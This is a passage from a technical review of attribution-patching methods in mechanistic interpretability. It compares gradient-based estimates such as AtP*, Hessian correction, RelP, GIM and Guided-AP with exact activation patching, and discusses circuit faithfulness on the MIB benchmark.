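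Linear estimates can also produce false positives. When a researcher disables a head in GPT-2 Small that writes the correct name, backup heads compensate over the full patch, so the measured effect is small. The slope at the start of the patch may not reflect this compensation, so attribution patching can flag the redundant head as important. Nanda sees some advantage in this error because the head does take part in the behaviour.

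### Normalisation and large patches

Normalisation gives a more specific explanation than patch size for the earlier finding that attribution patching fails on the residual stream. Transformers normalise the stream before each layer takes it as input, and the common methods all rescale the vector to a standard size. Nanda points out that whether a patch is small or large therefore depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream, not its absolute size.

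Suppose the stream is a vector of length 10 in a "plural" direction, and a patch replaces it with a vector of the same length in a "singular" direction, at right angles to the first. Normalisation divides the vector by its length, and M is the normalised vector's plural coordinate minus its singular coordinate. The patch changes M from 1 to −1, so the measured effect is −2. The first-order estimate is −1.

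The gradient-based estimate misses half of the effect because the vector's length changes during the patch. The first small step towards the new vector reduces the plural coordinate, but it also shortens the vector. Dividing by the smaller length restores the plural coordinate to almost exactly 1, so only the growth of the singular coordinate contributes to the slope at this point. By the end of the patch, the length is back to 10 and the plural coordinate is zero. The second-order estimate is −2.5, which overshoots the measured effect. A single head usually contributes only a small part of the stream, so patching it hardly changes the length and mostly avoids this problem.

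Nanda has another explanation for the error at the first MLP layer. In GPT-2 Small, that layer seems to work as an extension of the token vectors, and tokens are discrete. The later layers may not be able to use a point halfway between the vectors for two words, so there is little reason to expect a smooth path between them.

### Does the error arise at the component or after it?

Gradient-based estimates can miss the measured effect because of saturation at the patched neuron, or because of normalisation and attention heads downstream of it. Zhang and Wang argue that downstream curvature is the main cause. For neurons patched before the nonlinearity, they compared the second derivative of M with that of the neuron's own activation function. The second derivative of M was between 2 and 66 times larger across three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting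 the estimates with the activation function's curvature gave an error above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

This shows that the local curvature on its own is useless as a correction. I doubt that it shows where the error comes from. Write z for the neuron's input, f for its activation function and n = f(z) for its activation. By the chain rule,

d²M/dz² = (dM/dn) · f″(z) + (d²M/dn²) · f′(z)²

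The first term is the curvature of the neuron's own function, and the second is the curvature of everything after it. Zhang and Wang tested the correction ½f″(z)δ², which leaves out dM/dn, the neuron's influence on the output. That factor varies greatly between neurons and is negative for a neuron that favours "is" over "are". So even if all the curvature arose at the neuron, f″ alone could correlate poorly with the total, and half the corrections could have the wrong sign.

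Comparing patches before and after a neuron's nonlinearity is a more direct test, because the linear approximation has to cover the nonlinearity only when the patch comes before it. The gap between the two errors is large in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error is 35.4% for patches before the nonlinearity and 6.2% for patches after it. For a typical neuron, then, most of the error from patching before the nonlinearity seems to come from the nonlinearity itself.

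For attention heads, by contrast, all of the error arises downstream, because Zhang and Wang patch a head's output, which has no nonlinearity of its own left to pass through. This is consistent with their measurements on GPT-2, where the median estimate of L₃ for heads falls from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as fewer layers remain. But Gemma-2-2B shows no such trend. In either case, the full second derivative is the right quantity to compute, because it includes both terms.

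### Integrated gradients and the Hessian correction

Integrated gradients, applied to one component at a time, addresses both parts of the Taylor error because it uses the average slope along the whole patch. For the ReLU whose input goes from −1 to 1, the slope is 0 on half the path and 1 on the other half. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives the correct effect of 1.

However, each component needs its own path. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes for a single prompt. Moving all components together takes less compute but measures something different, as in the example of the two redundant plural neurons.

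Zhang and Wang propose computing the quadratic term without writing out the Hessian and adding it to the first-order estimate. One backward pass gives the gradient g, and a second differentiates the scalar g · δ to give the vector Hδ. Multiplying Hδ by δ gives the curvature in the direction of the patch. A single correction removes the quadratic term from the error but leaves the remainder. Repeating the correction at several points along the path also shrinks the remainder.

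Calculating these estimates for three of the functions above shows how much the number of steps can matter:

| Estimate | a³, from 1 to 2 | GELU, input from −1 to 1 | Attention weight, score lowered from 6 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 3 | −0.17 | −0.015 |
| Second-order, one step | 6 | 0.32 | −0.059 |
| Second-order, two steps | 6.75 | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| Second-order, five steps | 6.96 | 1.00 | −0.49 |
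| Exact change | 7 | 1 | −0.50 |

A single correction removes three quarters of the error for the cubic but barely helps with the saturated attention weight. The reliability score is about 3 for both GELU and the attention weight, so it would correctly flag both, but a flag doesn't mean one correction will be enough.

The shortcut that makes Zhang and Wang's method fast also introduces error. They compute one Hessian product for all components together and take each component's correction from it, but that product also contains the interactions between components. For the two redundant plural neurons, M falls by 1 only if both change, so each neuron's own curvature is zero and its correction should be zero. The joint product instead gives each neuron −0.5, as integrated gradients does when both are moved together.

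Zhang and colleagues estimate each component's own curvature by giving the patches random signs, so that the interactions average out over many repetitions. The interactions can still add a lot of noise. For the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on IOI, the median ratio of the combined interactions to a head's own curvature was 77. Computing a separate product for each component avoids this noise but loses much of the method's speed.

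The theory also does not explain all of the reported error. With enough steps, integrated gradients for single heads should converge to the measured effect. On IOI with Pythia-410M, the method's error on the five most important heads was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Either the gradient changes too sharply along the path for 35 steps to capture, or the estimates and measurements differ in some other way, such as rounding or the exact activation they patch.

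### RelP and GIM

Another approach is to change the rules of the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, start from attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique distributes the output score backwards through the network so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. Its rules treat parts of the nonlinear operations as constants:

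- In normalisation, the scaling factor is constant.
- In GELU, the factor Φ(x) is constant, so the slope is Φ(x) itself.
- In attention, the weights are constant, so a head becomes a fixed weighted sum.
- Where the model multiplies two values that both depend on the input, each gets half the credit.

RelP replaces the true slope with the slope of a simpler, linear network, which can better estimate the effect of a large patch without computing the quadratic term or the remainder. In the normalisation example, the vector has the same length before and after the patch, so treating the scaling factor as constant gives exactly the measured effect, −2, whereas the gradient gives −1. This may be why Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found their largest gains over attribution patching on the residual stream and MLP outputs, though they justify RelP's rules mainly by conservation and by the noise in ordinary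 gradients.

The other rules are less exact. When the input to GELU changes from −1 to 1, the output changes by 1. Holding the factor constant gives 0.32, which is too small but has the right sign. The half-credit rule is exact if the patch reduces both factors to zero. If both fall from 2 to 1, however, the product changes by −3, while the rule gives −2 and the gradient gives −4.

Holding the attention weights constant causes a larger error. Queries and keys affect the output only through those weights, so RelP assigns them no effect. It also misses any effect an earlier component has by changing where a later head attends. AtP*, by contrast, recomputes the weights to account for these changes.

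GIM, which Edin and colleagues proposed in 2025, also changes the backward pass through softmax and normalisation. It targets what they call self-repair. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens that carry the same information about the plural. If the score of one falls, softmax shifts weight to the other and the head's output stays the same, so the gradient with respect to either score is zero. According to Zhang and Wang, GIM removes the term in the softmax gradient that represents this compensation, so both scores receive credit.

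That may be the right answer for someone who wants to know which tokens the head relies on. But patching only one of the scores leaves the output unchanged, so GIM increases the approximation error in this example. Zhang and Wang also see GIM's purpose as finding the connections that make up a good circuit, which is a different goal from predicting the effect of a single patch.

### Patterns in the errors

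All of these methods try to correct the calculation. Zhang and colleagues instead measure a few errors directly and use them to predict the rest, which works only if the errors follow a pattern. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The comparison of calibration halves also showed that errors recur from prompt to prompt.

The errors also often share a sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neuron errors in a layer had the same sign in 43% of layer-prompt pairs on IOI, 47% on subject-verb agreement and 51% on factual completion. With thousands of neurons per layer, independent random signs would almost never produce such a majority. The pattern is stronger for attention heads after averaging over prompts. In two Qwen models, the net error across heads was 81% to 96% of the total absolute error, so about 90% to 98% of that total had the same sign.

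For a single prompt, Guided-AP measures the effects of 256 neurons in each layer. It picks 64 of them from across the range of estimated effects, takes the median of their errors and adds it to every estimate it hasn't checked. The other 192 are the neurons with the largest estimates. This partly corrects the total error, including the remainder, without computing second derivatives.

Shifting the estimates by the median error works better than shifting them by the mean because a few errors are very large. Suppose five neurons have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.5, for a total of 0.58. Shifting all five estimates by the median of 0.02 reduces the total to 0.5. Shifting them by the mean of 0.116 raises it to 0.77, because the four small errors grow by more in total than the large one shrinks.

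The sample has to be representative too. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Shifting an estimate improves it only if the shift has the same sign as the estimate's error and is less than twice as large. If a head's error is 0.3 on one prompt and −0.3 on the next, no fixed shift can reduce it on both, so the head has to be measured on each prompt.

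## Which attribution methods come closest to the measured effects?

Which method is most accurate depends mostly on the kind of component. For single neurons after the nonlinearity, plain attribution patching is accurate to within a few per cent, and a few direct measurements improve its accuracy more than second derivatives do. For attention heads, Hessian correction and integrated gradients are far more accurate than attribution patching on some tasks and barely better on others. RelP has its largest advantage on whole MLP outputs and the residual stream.

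### The cost of finding the important components

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the compute needed to find the most important components, instead of by approximation error. They ranked components by estimated effect, tested them in that order with activation patching, and counted the forward passes needed to reach all K components with the largest measured effects. If the three most important components are at positions 1, 2 and 40 in the estimated ranking, finding all three takes 40 patches plus the compute for the estimates, whereas a perfect ranking would need only three patches. One badly underestimated component can therefore account for most of the score, while an overestimated one adds only one patch.

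On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching beat every alternative tested, including measuring components in random order and patching random subsets or blocks of components together. AtP* found important components that attribution patching had ranked far too low. It still missed some, but relaxing the target to 90% of the important components showed that these were a small minority. GradDrop always requires extra backward passes, so on some prompts the softmax fix without GradDrop scored better overall. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text than on matched prompts.

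Kramár and colleagues also provide a check for missed components. They patch random subsets of the components outside the shortlist and, for each component, compare the average change in the output metric when the subset includes it with the average change when it doesn't. From these differences, a researcher can calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest missed effect. The check assumes that effects roughly add up, so it could still miss two redundant neurons.

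Counting forward passes in this way tests only the order of the estimates, not their size.

### RelP's correlations

The main evidence for RelP has a similar limitation, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compare its estimates with the measured effects using Pearson correlation, which is unaffected by the scale of the estimates. They used 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped, and eight models: three sizes of GPT-2, two of Pythia, two of Qwen2, and Gemma-2-2B. RelP correlated better than attribution patching across these models, with the largest gaps for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP, and both methods used the same amount of compute.

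A correlation of 0.006 means that attribution patching's estimates had almost no linear relationship to the measured effects. The method may not have failed on every layer, because large values dominate a Pearson correlation and one badly misestimated layer could cause much of the drop. Nanda had already found that the first MLP layer was a problem in GPT-2 Small. RelP would still be the better choice for ranking whole layers on this task, but these results are for entire MLP outputs and don't show that RelP is equally accurate for individual neurons.

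### Hessian correction and integrated gradients

Zhang and Wang compared errors directly on attention heads. The table shows the mean absolute error, as a percentage of the range of effects, on the five heads with the largest measured effects. The last row gives the number of backward passes per head on each prompt.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Hessian correction, one step | Hessian correction, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
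|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too expensive |
| Backward passes | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

One-step correction more than doubles the error on Pythia-410M. The patches on this task are so large that the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the rest of the path, and the correction overshoots. The function M(a) = 1 − e^(−a), which levels off as a grows, behaves in the same way:

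- For a patch from 0 to 1, the measured effect is 0.63. The first-order estimate is 1 and the second-order estimate is 0.5, so the correction helps.
- For a patch from 0 to 3, the measured effect is 0.95. The first-order estimate is 3 and the second-order estimate is −1.5, which is even further off and has the wrong sign. Five steps give 0.88.

On Pythia-410M, the overshoot mainly affects a few important heads. In a separate test on IOI, which replaced activations with those from another prompt, the one-step correction lowered the median error over all heads from 13.3% to 8.5%. The correction would look successful from the median alone, but a median can hide overshoot on a few heads.

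Factual recall is difficult for all of these methods. The error stays above 40% on four of the five models Zhang and Wang tested, and the best result on the fifth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is 32%. These are very large errors. In the earlier five-component example, estimating zero for every component would give an error of 36%.

Zhang and Wang don't explain why the error stays so high on factual recall. Their factual prompts replace one token with a random one, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their year-completion task does the same. Five-step correction lowered the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 19.5% to 6.5% on year completion, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual recall.

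Using too few steps also seems unlikely to be the cause. Coarse steps should affect the two multi-step methods differently, yet their errors on factual recall are within half a percentage point of each other on all three models where both ran. As with IOI on Pythia-410M, the estimates and the reference may not measure quite the same thing, but this is only a guess. The problem mainly affects the most important heads. Over all heads of Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, one-step correction cut the median error from 7.4% to 0.8%.

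### The cost of a better estimate

Five-step Hessian correction and integrated gradients are about equally accurate at ten backward passes per head. Zhang and Wang found no significant difference on seven of nine combinations of model and task. Hessian correction was more accurate on the other two, by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points.

They also report that Hessian correction beats integrated gradients on Pythia-410M with 3.5 times less compute. But they ran integrated gradients with 35 backward passes, which was less accurate than with ten, so the result is weak evidence that Hessian correction is more efficient.

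Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, because each head needs its own ten forward and ten backward passes on every prompt. Activation patching needs just one forward pass per head and gives the exact effect. Integrated gradients for single heads is therefore useful for testing the theory, but it makes little sense as a way to save compute.

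One-step Hessian correction avoids this problem by sharing its backward passes among all heads. In timings on three models, it took less than three times as long as attribution patching. However, sharing introduces the interaction noise described earlier. Taking several steps makes sharing harder, because isolating a head's effect requires moving only that head to the intermediate points.

### Can the score identify bad estimates in advance?

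A researcher could save compute by correcting only the estimates with high reliability scores, which are more likely to be wrong. For Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang tested how well the score identifies estimates that are off by more than half. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.70, which means that in a random pair of one such estimate and one more accurate estimate, the worse one has the higher score 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

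The weak overall result comes largely from components with tiny patches or effects. When Zhang and Wang divided the components into quarters by patch size or by effect size, the AUC was above 0.97 in the upper three quarters on every model they evaluated. The first-order estimates in the lowest quarter are often close to zero, and dividing by them makes the score erratic.

The compute saved by the score depends on the threshold and on the error statistic. Selective correction can fix the worst estimates without improving the typical one much. On IOI with GPT-2 Small, correcting only the heads with scores above 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement in the top-five error with 28% of the compute. On Gemma-2-2B, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 19% of the components, but correcting them lowered the median error by only 30%, compared with 90% for correcting everything.

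### Guided-AP

Zhang and colleagues published Guided-AP in October 2026. For one prompt and one MLP layer, the full procedure is as follows.

1. Run attribution patching to estimate the effect of every neuron in the layer.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups. Pick eight neurons at random from each group and measure these 64 with activation patching. This is the pilot sample.
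3. Subtract the estimated effect of each pilot neuron from its measured effect, and take the median of the 64 errors.
4. Measure the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Use the measured effects for these 256 neurons. For every other neuron, add the median error to the estimate.

For example, if the median error is −0.002, an unmeasured neuron with an estimated effect of −0.010 gets a corrected estimate of −0.012. Steps 2 and 3 fix the small error that most neurons share, and step 4 removes many of the large individual errors.

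Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. It lowered the mean absolute error by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. These reductions are relative to a baseline that uses the same amount of time to replace the largest estimates with exact measurements and leaves the rest uncorrected. This baseline is stronger than plain attribution patching.

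Another comparison covers several methods on 30 prompts per task. Each error below is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects, and running times are in seconds per layer. The Hessian correction and integrated gradients apply only to the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

| Method | IOI | Factual completion | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% (0.3 s) | 1.83% (0.3 s) | 1.40% (0.3 s) |
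| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.29% (2.6 s) | 1.73% (1.3 s) | 0.91% (1.7 s) |
| Hessian correction, one step | 1.32% (18.7 s) | 1.76% (18.7 s) | 1.03% (18.8 s) |
| Hessian correction, five steps | 1.31% (169 s) | 1.76% (169 s) | 0.93% (170 s) |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% (147 s) | 1.76% (147 s) | 0.92% (146 s) |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% (2.7 s) | 1.23% (1.3 s) | 0.72% (1.6 s) |
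| Activation patching of every neuron | 0% (125 s) | 0% (53 s) | 0% (69 s) |

Five-step Hessian correction took longer on 256 neurons than activation patching took on all 14,336. Both derivative methods leave most of the error because they correct only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, and even perfect corrections to those would not reduce the errors on the thousands of others. Guided-AP applies its shift to every neuron.

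The table also shows that attribution patching was off by less than 2% before any correction, so there was little error to remove. Both Guided-AP and the exact checks found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP therefore adds little for someone who wants a shortlist of neurons. It is more useful for adding up the effects of thousands of neurons, because small errors with the same sign accumulate.

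Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy required. For an average error of at most 1% on IOI, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer. Exact checks alone took 16.4 seconds because reaching that accuracy required measuring 2,416 neurons. On subject-verb agreement, 32 exact checks reached the target in 0.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.3 seconds. On factual completion, Guided-AP didn't reach the 1% target with its budget of 256 measurements.

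### Larger models and averages over prompts

Guided-AP also works on Qwen3-32B, which has 25,600 neurons per layer. Measuring 1% of them lowered the error by 17% on IOI, 18% on factual completion and 14% on subject-verb agreement, again compared with exact checks in the same time. There is less evidence than for Gemma, with only 10, 31 and 40 prompts. Exact checks took 5.9 to 14.7 times as long to match Guided-AP's errors. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, and the smallest ratio, on subject-verb agreement, fell from 5.9 to 2.6 when they used a more precise reference.

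With a fixed budget of 256, the benefit of Guided-AP shrinks as the number of neurons grows. On subject-verb agreement with Qwen3-14B, it lowered the error by 19% among 1,024 randomly chosen neurons, but by only 11% in the full layer of 17,408.

A second version of Guided-AP estimates each attention head's average effect over many prompts. It makes 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts, calculates the mean error for each measured head, and adds this error to the head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, its estimates had 75% less error than plain attribution patching for Qwen3-8B and 79% less for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

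On IOI with Qwen2.5, however, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they measured each head on the prompts where its estimated effect was large. Suppose a head's error is 0.4 on 10 such prompts and zero on the other 40. Its average error is 0.08, but a correction based only on the measured prompts would subtract 0.4, leaving an error of −0.32, four times the original size. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this bias, but would use more of the measurements on small effects.

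Even where the calibration works, Zhang and colleagues project that it needs about 500 to 2,700 prompts before it beats using the same compute on exact checks.

### Component type and patch size

The Hessian correction helps much more at some patch locations than at others. Zhang and Wang found that one-step correction reduced the typical error by 72% to 90% for attention heads, by 56% to 67% for neurons patched before the nonlinearity, and by only 2% to 7% for neurons patched after it, where errors were already small. They recommend plain attribution patching in this last case, which is the usual one in neuron-based analysis.

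One-step correction can help much less when patches are larger, even for the same kind of component. On Pythia-1B, it lowered the median error from 12.8% to 1.4% when the replacement activations came from another prompt. In a run with random tokens and unusually large patches, it lowered the error only from 42.6% to 34.0%. More natural changes can also produce large patches. When Zhang and Wang replaced one landmark with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the correction reduced the mean absolute error by 54% on GPT-2 and 59% on Pythia-410M.

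These differences make it risky to combine results from separate studies into one ranking. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their main comparison because it works at a different granularity, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it either. RelP's correlation of 0.956 on whole MLP outputs can't be compared with Guided-AP's 1% error on single neurons.

### Who made the comparisons

Each method's favourable accuracy results above come from its own developers. Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, also co-wrote the AtP* and RelP studies. Two of Guided-AP's three authors developed the Hessian correction, so the finding that it is slow and barely helps on Gemma's neurons comes partly from its own developers.

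The tests of AtP* in the Hessian correction and Guided-AP papers left out queries and keys, where its softmax fix applies and its gains were largest. On the outputs of attention heads in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for their own version of AtP* and 1.0% for one-step Hessian correction. When Zhang and colleagues chose which MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B to measure exactly, using AtP* instead of attribution patching barely changed the error. On subject-verb agreement, for example, it was 0.90% with AtP* and 0.91% with attribution patching.

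In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) provide independent evidence on RelP and EAP-IG, the variant that averages gradients while all components move together. They applied both methods to six tasks and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The average rank correlation between the two methods' scores on the same prompt was only 0.36. They didn't compare either method with activation patching, so this doesn't show which is more accurate. But if both methods' scores had a rank correlation above 0.83 with the measured effects, their correlation with each other would have to be higher than 0.36. So on a typical prompt, at least one of the methods must rank components quite differently from activation patching. Some disagreement between EAP-IG and activation patching is expected, because EAP-IG doesn't isolate the effect of patching one component.

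## Does a smaller error per component give a better circuit?

Reducing a large error per component usually gives a better circuit, but even exact effects don't guarantee a good one, because each is the effect of changing a single component. Testing a circuit means keeping the k top-ranked components and ablating all the others together.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Write M(C) for the output metric when only the circuit C keeps its activations, M(all) for the full model, and M(none) for the model with everything ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define faithfulness as

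faithfulness = (M(C) − M(none)) / (M(all) − M(none))

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone gives the same M as the full model. Circuit completeness puts the rest of the model through the same formula:

completeness = (M(all except C) − M(none)) / (M(all) − M(none))

Despite the name, the ideal value is 0. A high value means the model can still produce the behaviour without the circuit, so something is missing from the circuit.

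Older tests of attribution rankings measure the same two properties. Sufficiency is the drop in the predicted probability when only the top-ranked parts remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those parts are removed. A good ranking has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Both tests work for input tokens and neurons. The simplest version for neurons is to ablate the top-ranked ones and measure the drop in probability.

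### Two neurons that can each do the job

Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, determine M, the plural verb's lead in the running example. A and B are redundant, like the two plural neurons discussed earlier. M gains 2.5 if at least one of them keeps its plural value. C adds 0.5 on its own. M is 3.0 in the full model and 0 with all three ablated.

| Circuit | M with only the circuit | Faithfulness | M without the circuit | Completeness |
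|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 0.17 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| A | 2.5 | 0.83 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 3.0 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| A and B | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| A, B and C | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Activation patching finds an effect of 0 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C. Attribution patching can match all three exactly, for example if M = 2.5(a + b − ab) + 0.5c, where a, b and c run from 0 (ablated) to 1 (plural value). When all three are 1, the slope with respect to a is 2.5(1 − b) = 0, and the slope with respect to b is also 0. Every neuron has an approximation error of zero, yet C ranks first. In a real model, thousands of neurons with tiny effects would also rank above A and B, so even a circuit of several hundred neurons could leave out both.

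If all three neurons move together, integrated gradients splits the joint effect of A and B equally between them. It therefore ranks both above the third neuron, even though its error on each is 1.25.

The circuit of A and C shows why faithfulness isn't enough. It reproduces M perfectly, which might suggest that A is where the model stores the plural, but ablating A changes nothing.

A second-order expansion shows what the single-component effects leave out. When several components change together, the change in M is roughly

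(sum of the single-component effects) + (sum over all pairs of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ)

Hᵢⱼ holds the off-diagonal terms of the Hessian, which are the second derivatives with respect to two different components. They measure how much the slope for one component depends on the other. For A and B, Hᵢⱼ is −2.5 and both changes are −1, so the pair's term is −2.5, which is the entire joint effect. Zhang and Wang leave such terms out of their correction because patching one component at a time doesn't involve them, but they acknowledge that the terms affect circuit-level scores.

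Including every pair would be a lot of work, since the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs, and it might still not be enough. If any one of three neurons could do the job alone, removing any two would change nothing, and all the pairwise terms in the corresponding function would also be zero.

### Self-repair

Self-repair occurs when a researcher ablates one component of a model and others compensate. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) lists several sources of self-repair from earlier work, including backup attention heads and normalisation. If ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, normalisation scales up what remains.

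They add softmax to the list. A head can shift its attention between two tokens that carry the same information, so its output changes only if a researcher ablates both scores.

To see how common this is, Edin and colleagues searched the most important 1% of attention weights for cases where at least two tokens had noticeable weight and nearly equal influence on the output. Every input contained such cases, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset, although these counts also depend on the thresholds for "noticeable" and "nearly equal". In the cases from Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the two largest scores together had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately.

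Their method, GIM, is meant to estimate this joint effect. During the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax with every score divided by 2, which spreads the attention more evenly. Suppose a head gives three tokens attention weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the tokens carry the values 1, 1 and 0. The ordinary gradient for the first score is about 0.005. After the division, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the gradient rises to about 0.015. The first score gets more credit because more of the attention now goes to the third token, which has a different value. Zhang and Wang are therefore only loosely right when they say that this step removes the self-repair term from the gradient.

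GIM also shares RelP's normalisation and half-credit rules, which may matter more than the softmax change. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three in turn and measured comprehensiveness on input tokens for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. For Gemma-2-2B, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.37 without the normalisation rule and to 0.09 without the half-credit rule, but only to 0.53 without the softmax change. They didn't repeat this test on circuits.

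Whether a joint estimate is better depends on the question. Edin and colleagues assume that any change earlier in the model affects all the interacting attention scores at once, an assumption they call naive. If a change affects only one score, the ordinary gradient is more accurate.

### Do better estimates find the right heads?

Zhang and Wang tested whether their Hessian correction selects better heads as well as reducing the error. On Greater-Than, a year-completion task, the top five heads by attribution patching in GPT-2 Small included 70.1% of the true top five on average. Five-step Hessian correction raised this to 83.2%, a gain of about two-thirds of a head. Integrated gradients reached 73.0%. On Pythia-410M, the same correction raised the overlap from 76.0% to 79.6%.

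On IOI in GPT-2 Small, one-step correction found all of the true top 20 heads, while attribution patching found 19, missing the repeated-name head described earlier.

However, the "true" heads in these comparisons are the ones with the largest measured effects when patched one at a time, so ranking A and B last would count as correct. The overlap confirms that the corrected estimates agree better with activation patching, but testing whether the selected heads work as a circuit requires ablating everything else.

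### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to run that test in the same way for every method. Its circuit track covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Most of the methods score edges, the connections between components. For each method, the benchmark:

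1. builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges;
2. ablates everything outside each circuit with activations from a paired prompt;
3. computes the faithfulness of each circuit and plots it against circuit size.

Two scores summarise the curve. If k is the share of edges in the circuit Cₖ, then

CPR = ∫ faithfulness(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − faithfulness(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. If faithfulness is 1.5 over half the range and 0.5 over the other half, CPR is 1 but CMD is 0.5. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is more useful for finding components that help the model do the task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including its mistakes.

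CPR can exceed 1 because some components reduce how strongly the model favours the correct answer. A circuit that leaves them out favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. This raises CPR but makes the circuit's behaviour less like the model's.

The choice of ablation also affects the scores. Suppose a circuit gives M = 1.5 and the full model gives 3.0. If M is 0 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 0.5. If the ablation instead uses activations from the prompt "The parent", the fully ablated model favours the singular verb. If M is −3.0 in that case and the circuit still gives 1.5, faithfulness is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues, say that the paired prompt largely defines the task. In IOI, for example, swapping a name for a random one turns the task into a choice between the correct name and a random name.

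Circuits also score best when researchers use the same ablation to find and test them. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, edge attribution patching (EAP) had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.03 when it used activations from the paired prompt, as the benchmark does, and 0.29 when it used average activations.

### Exact effects on MIB

MIB includes exact activation patching of every edge, which has no approximation error, on the models small enough to allow it. The table compares exact patching with three estimates, and each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

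| Method | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Hessian correction, five steps | 2.24 / 0.03 | 1.76 / 0.02 | 1.33 / 0.03 |

Exact patching gives the best circuits on GPT-2 but has by far the worst CMD on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They used fewer prompts for exact patching because it takes so long, and exact patching ignores what happens when several edges change together.

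The last row, from Zhang and Wang, suggests that the number of prompts matters more here than ignoring joint changes. Five-step Hessian correction also estimates each edge's effect separately, so it ignores joint changes, yet its circuits on Qwen are good. If single-edge effects were the problem, accurate estimates of them should also give bad circuits.

A result from a small test model is harder to explain. Mueller and colleagues trained the model to perform IOI with a known circuit, so they could check how well each method's scores separate the circuit's edges from the rest. A perfect method would get 1. EAP got 0.73, randomly assigned scores got 0.44, and exact patching got 0.28. Using too few prompts would normally move exact patching's result towards the random one, not below it.

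In Zhang and Wang's tests, more accurate estimates generally gave better circuits. Their five-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six settings. The exception was IOI on Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.29 and the correction had 2.15. The one-step correction was less consistent, with a lower CPR than EAP-IG in three settings. Small differences in CMD between papers aren't reliable, though, since Mueller and colleagues report 0.15 for EAP on IOI with Qwen, while Zhang and Wang report 0.04.

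### GIM has larger errors but better circuits

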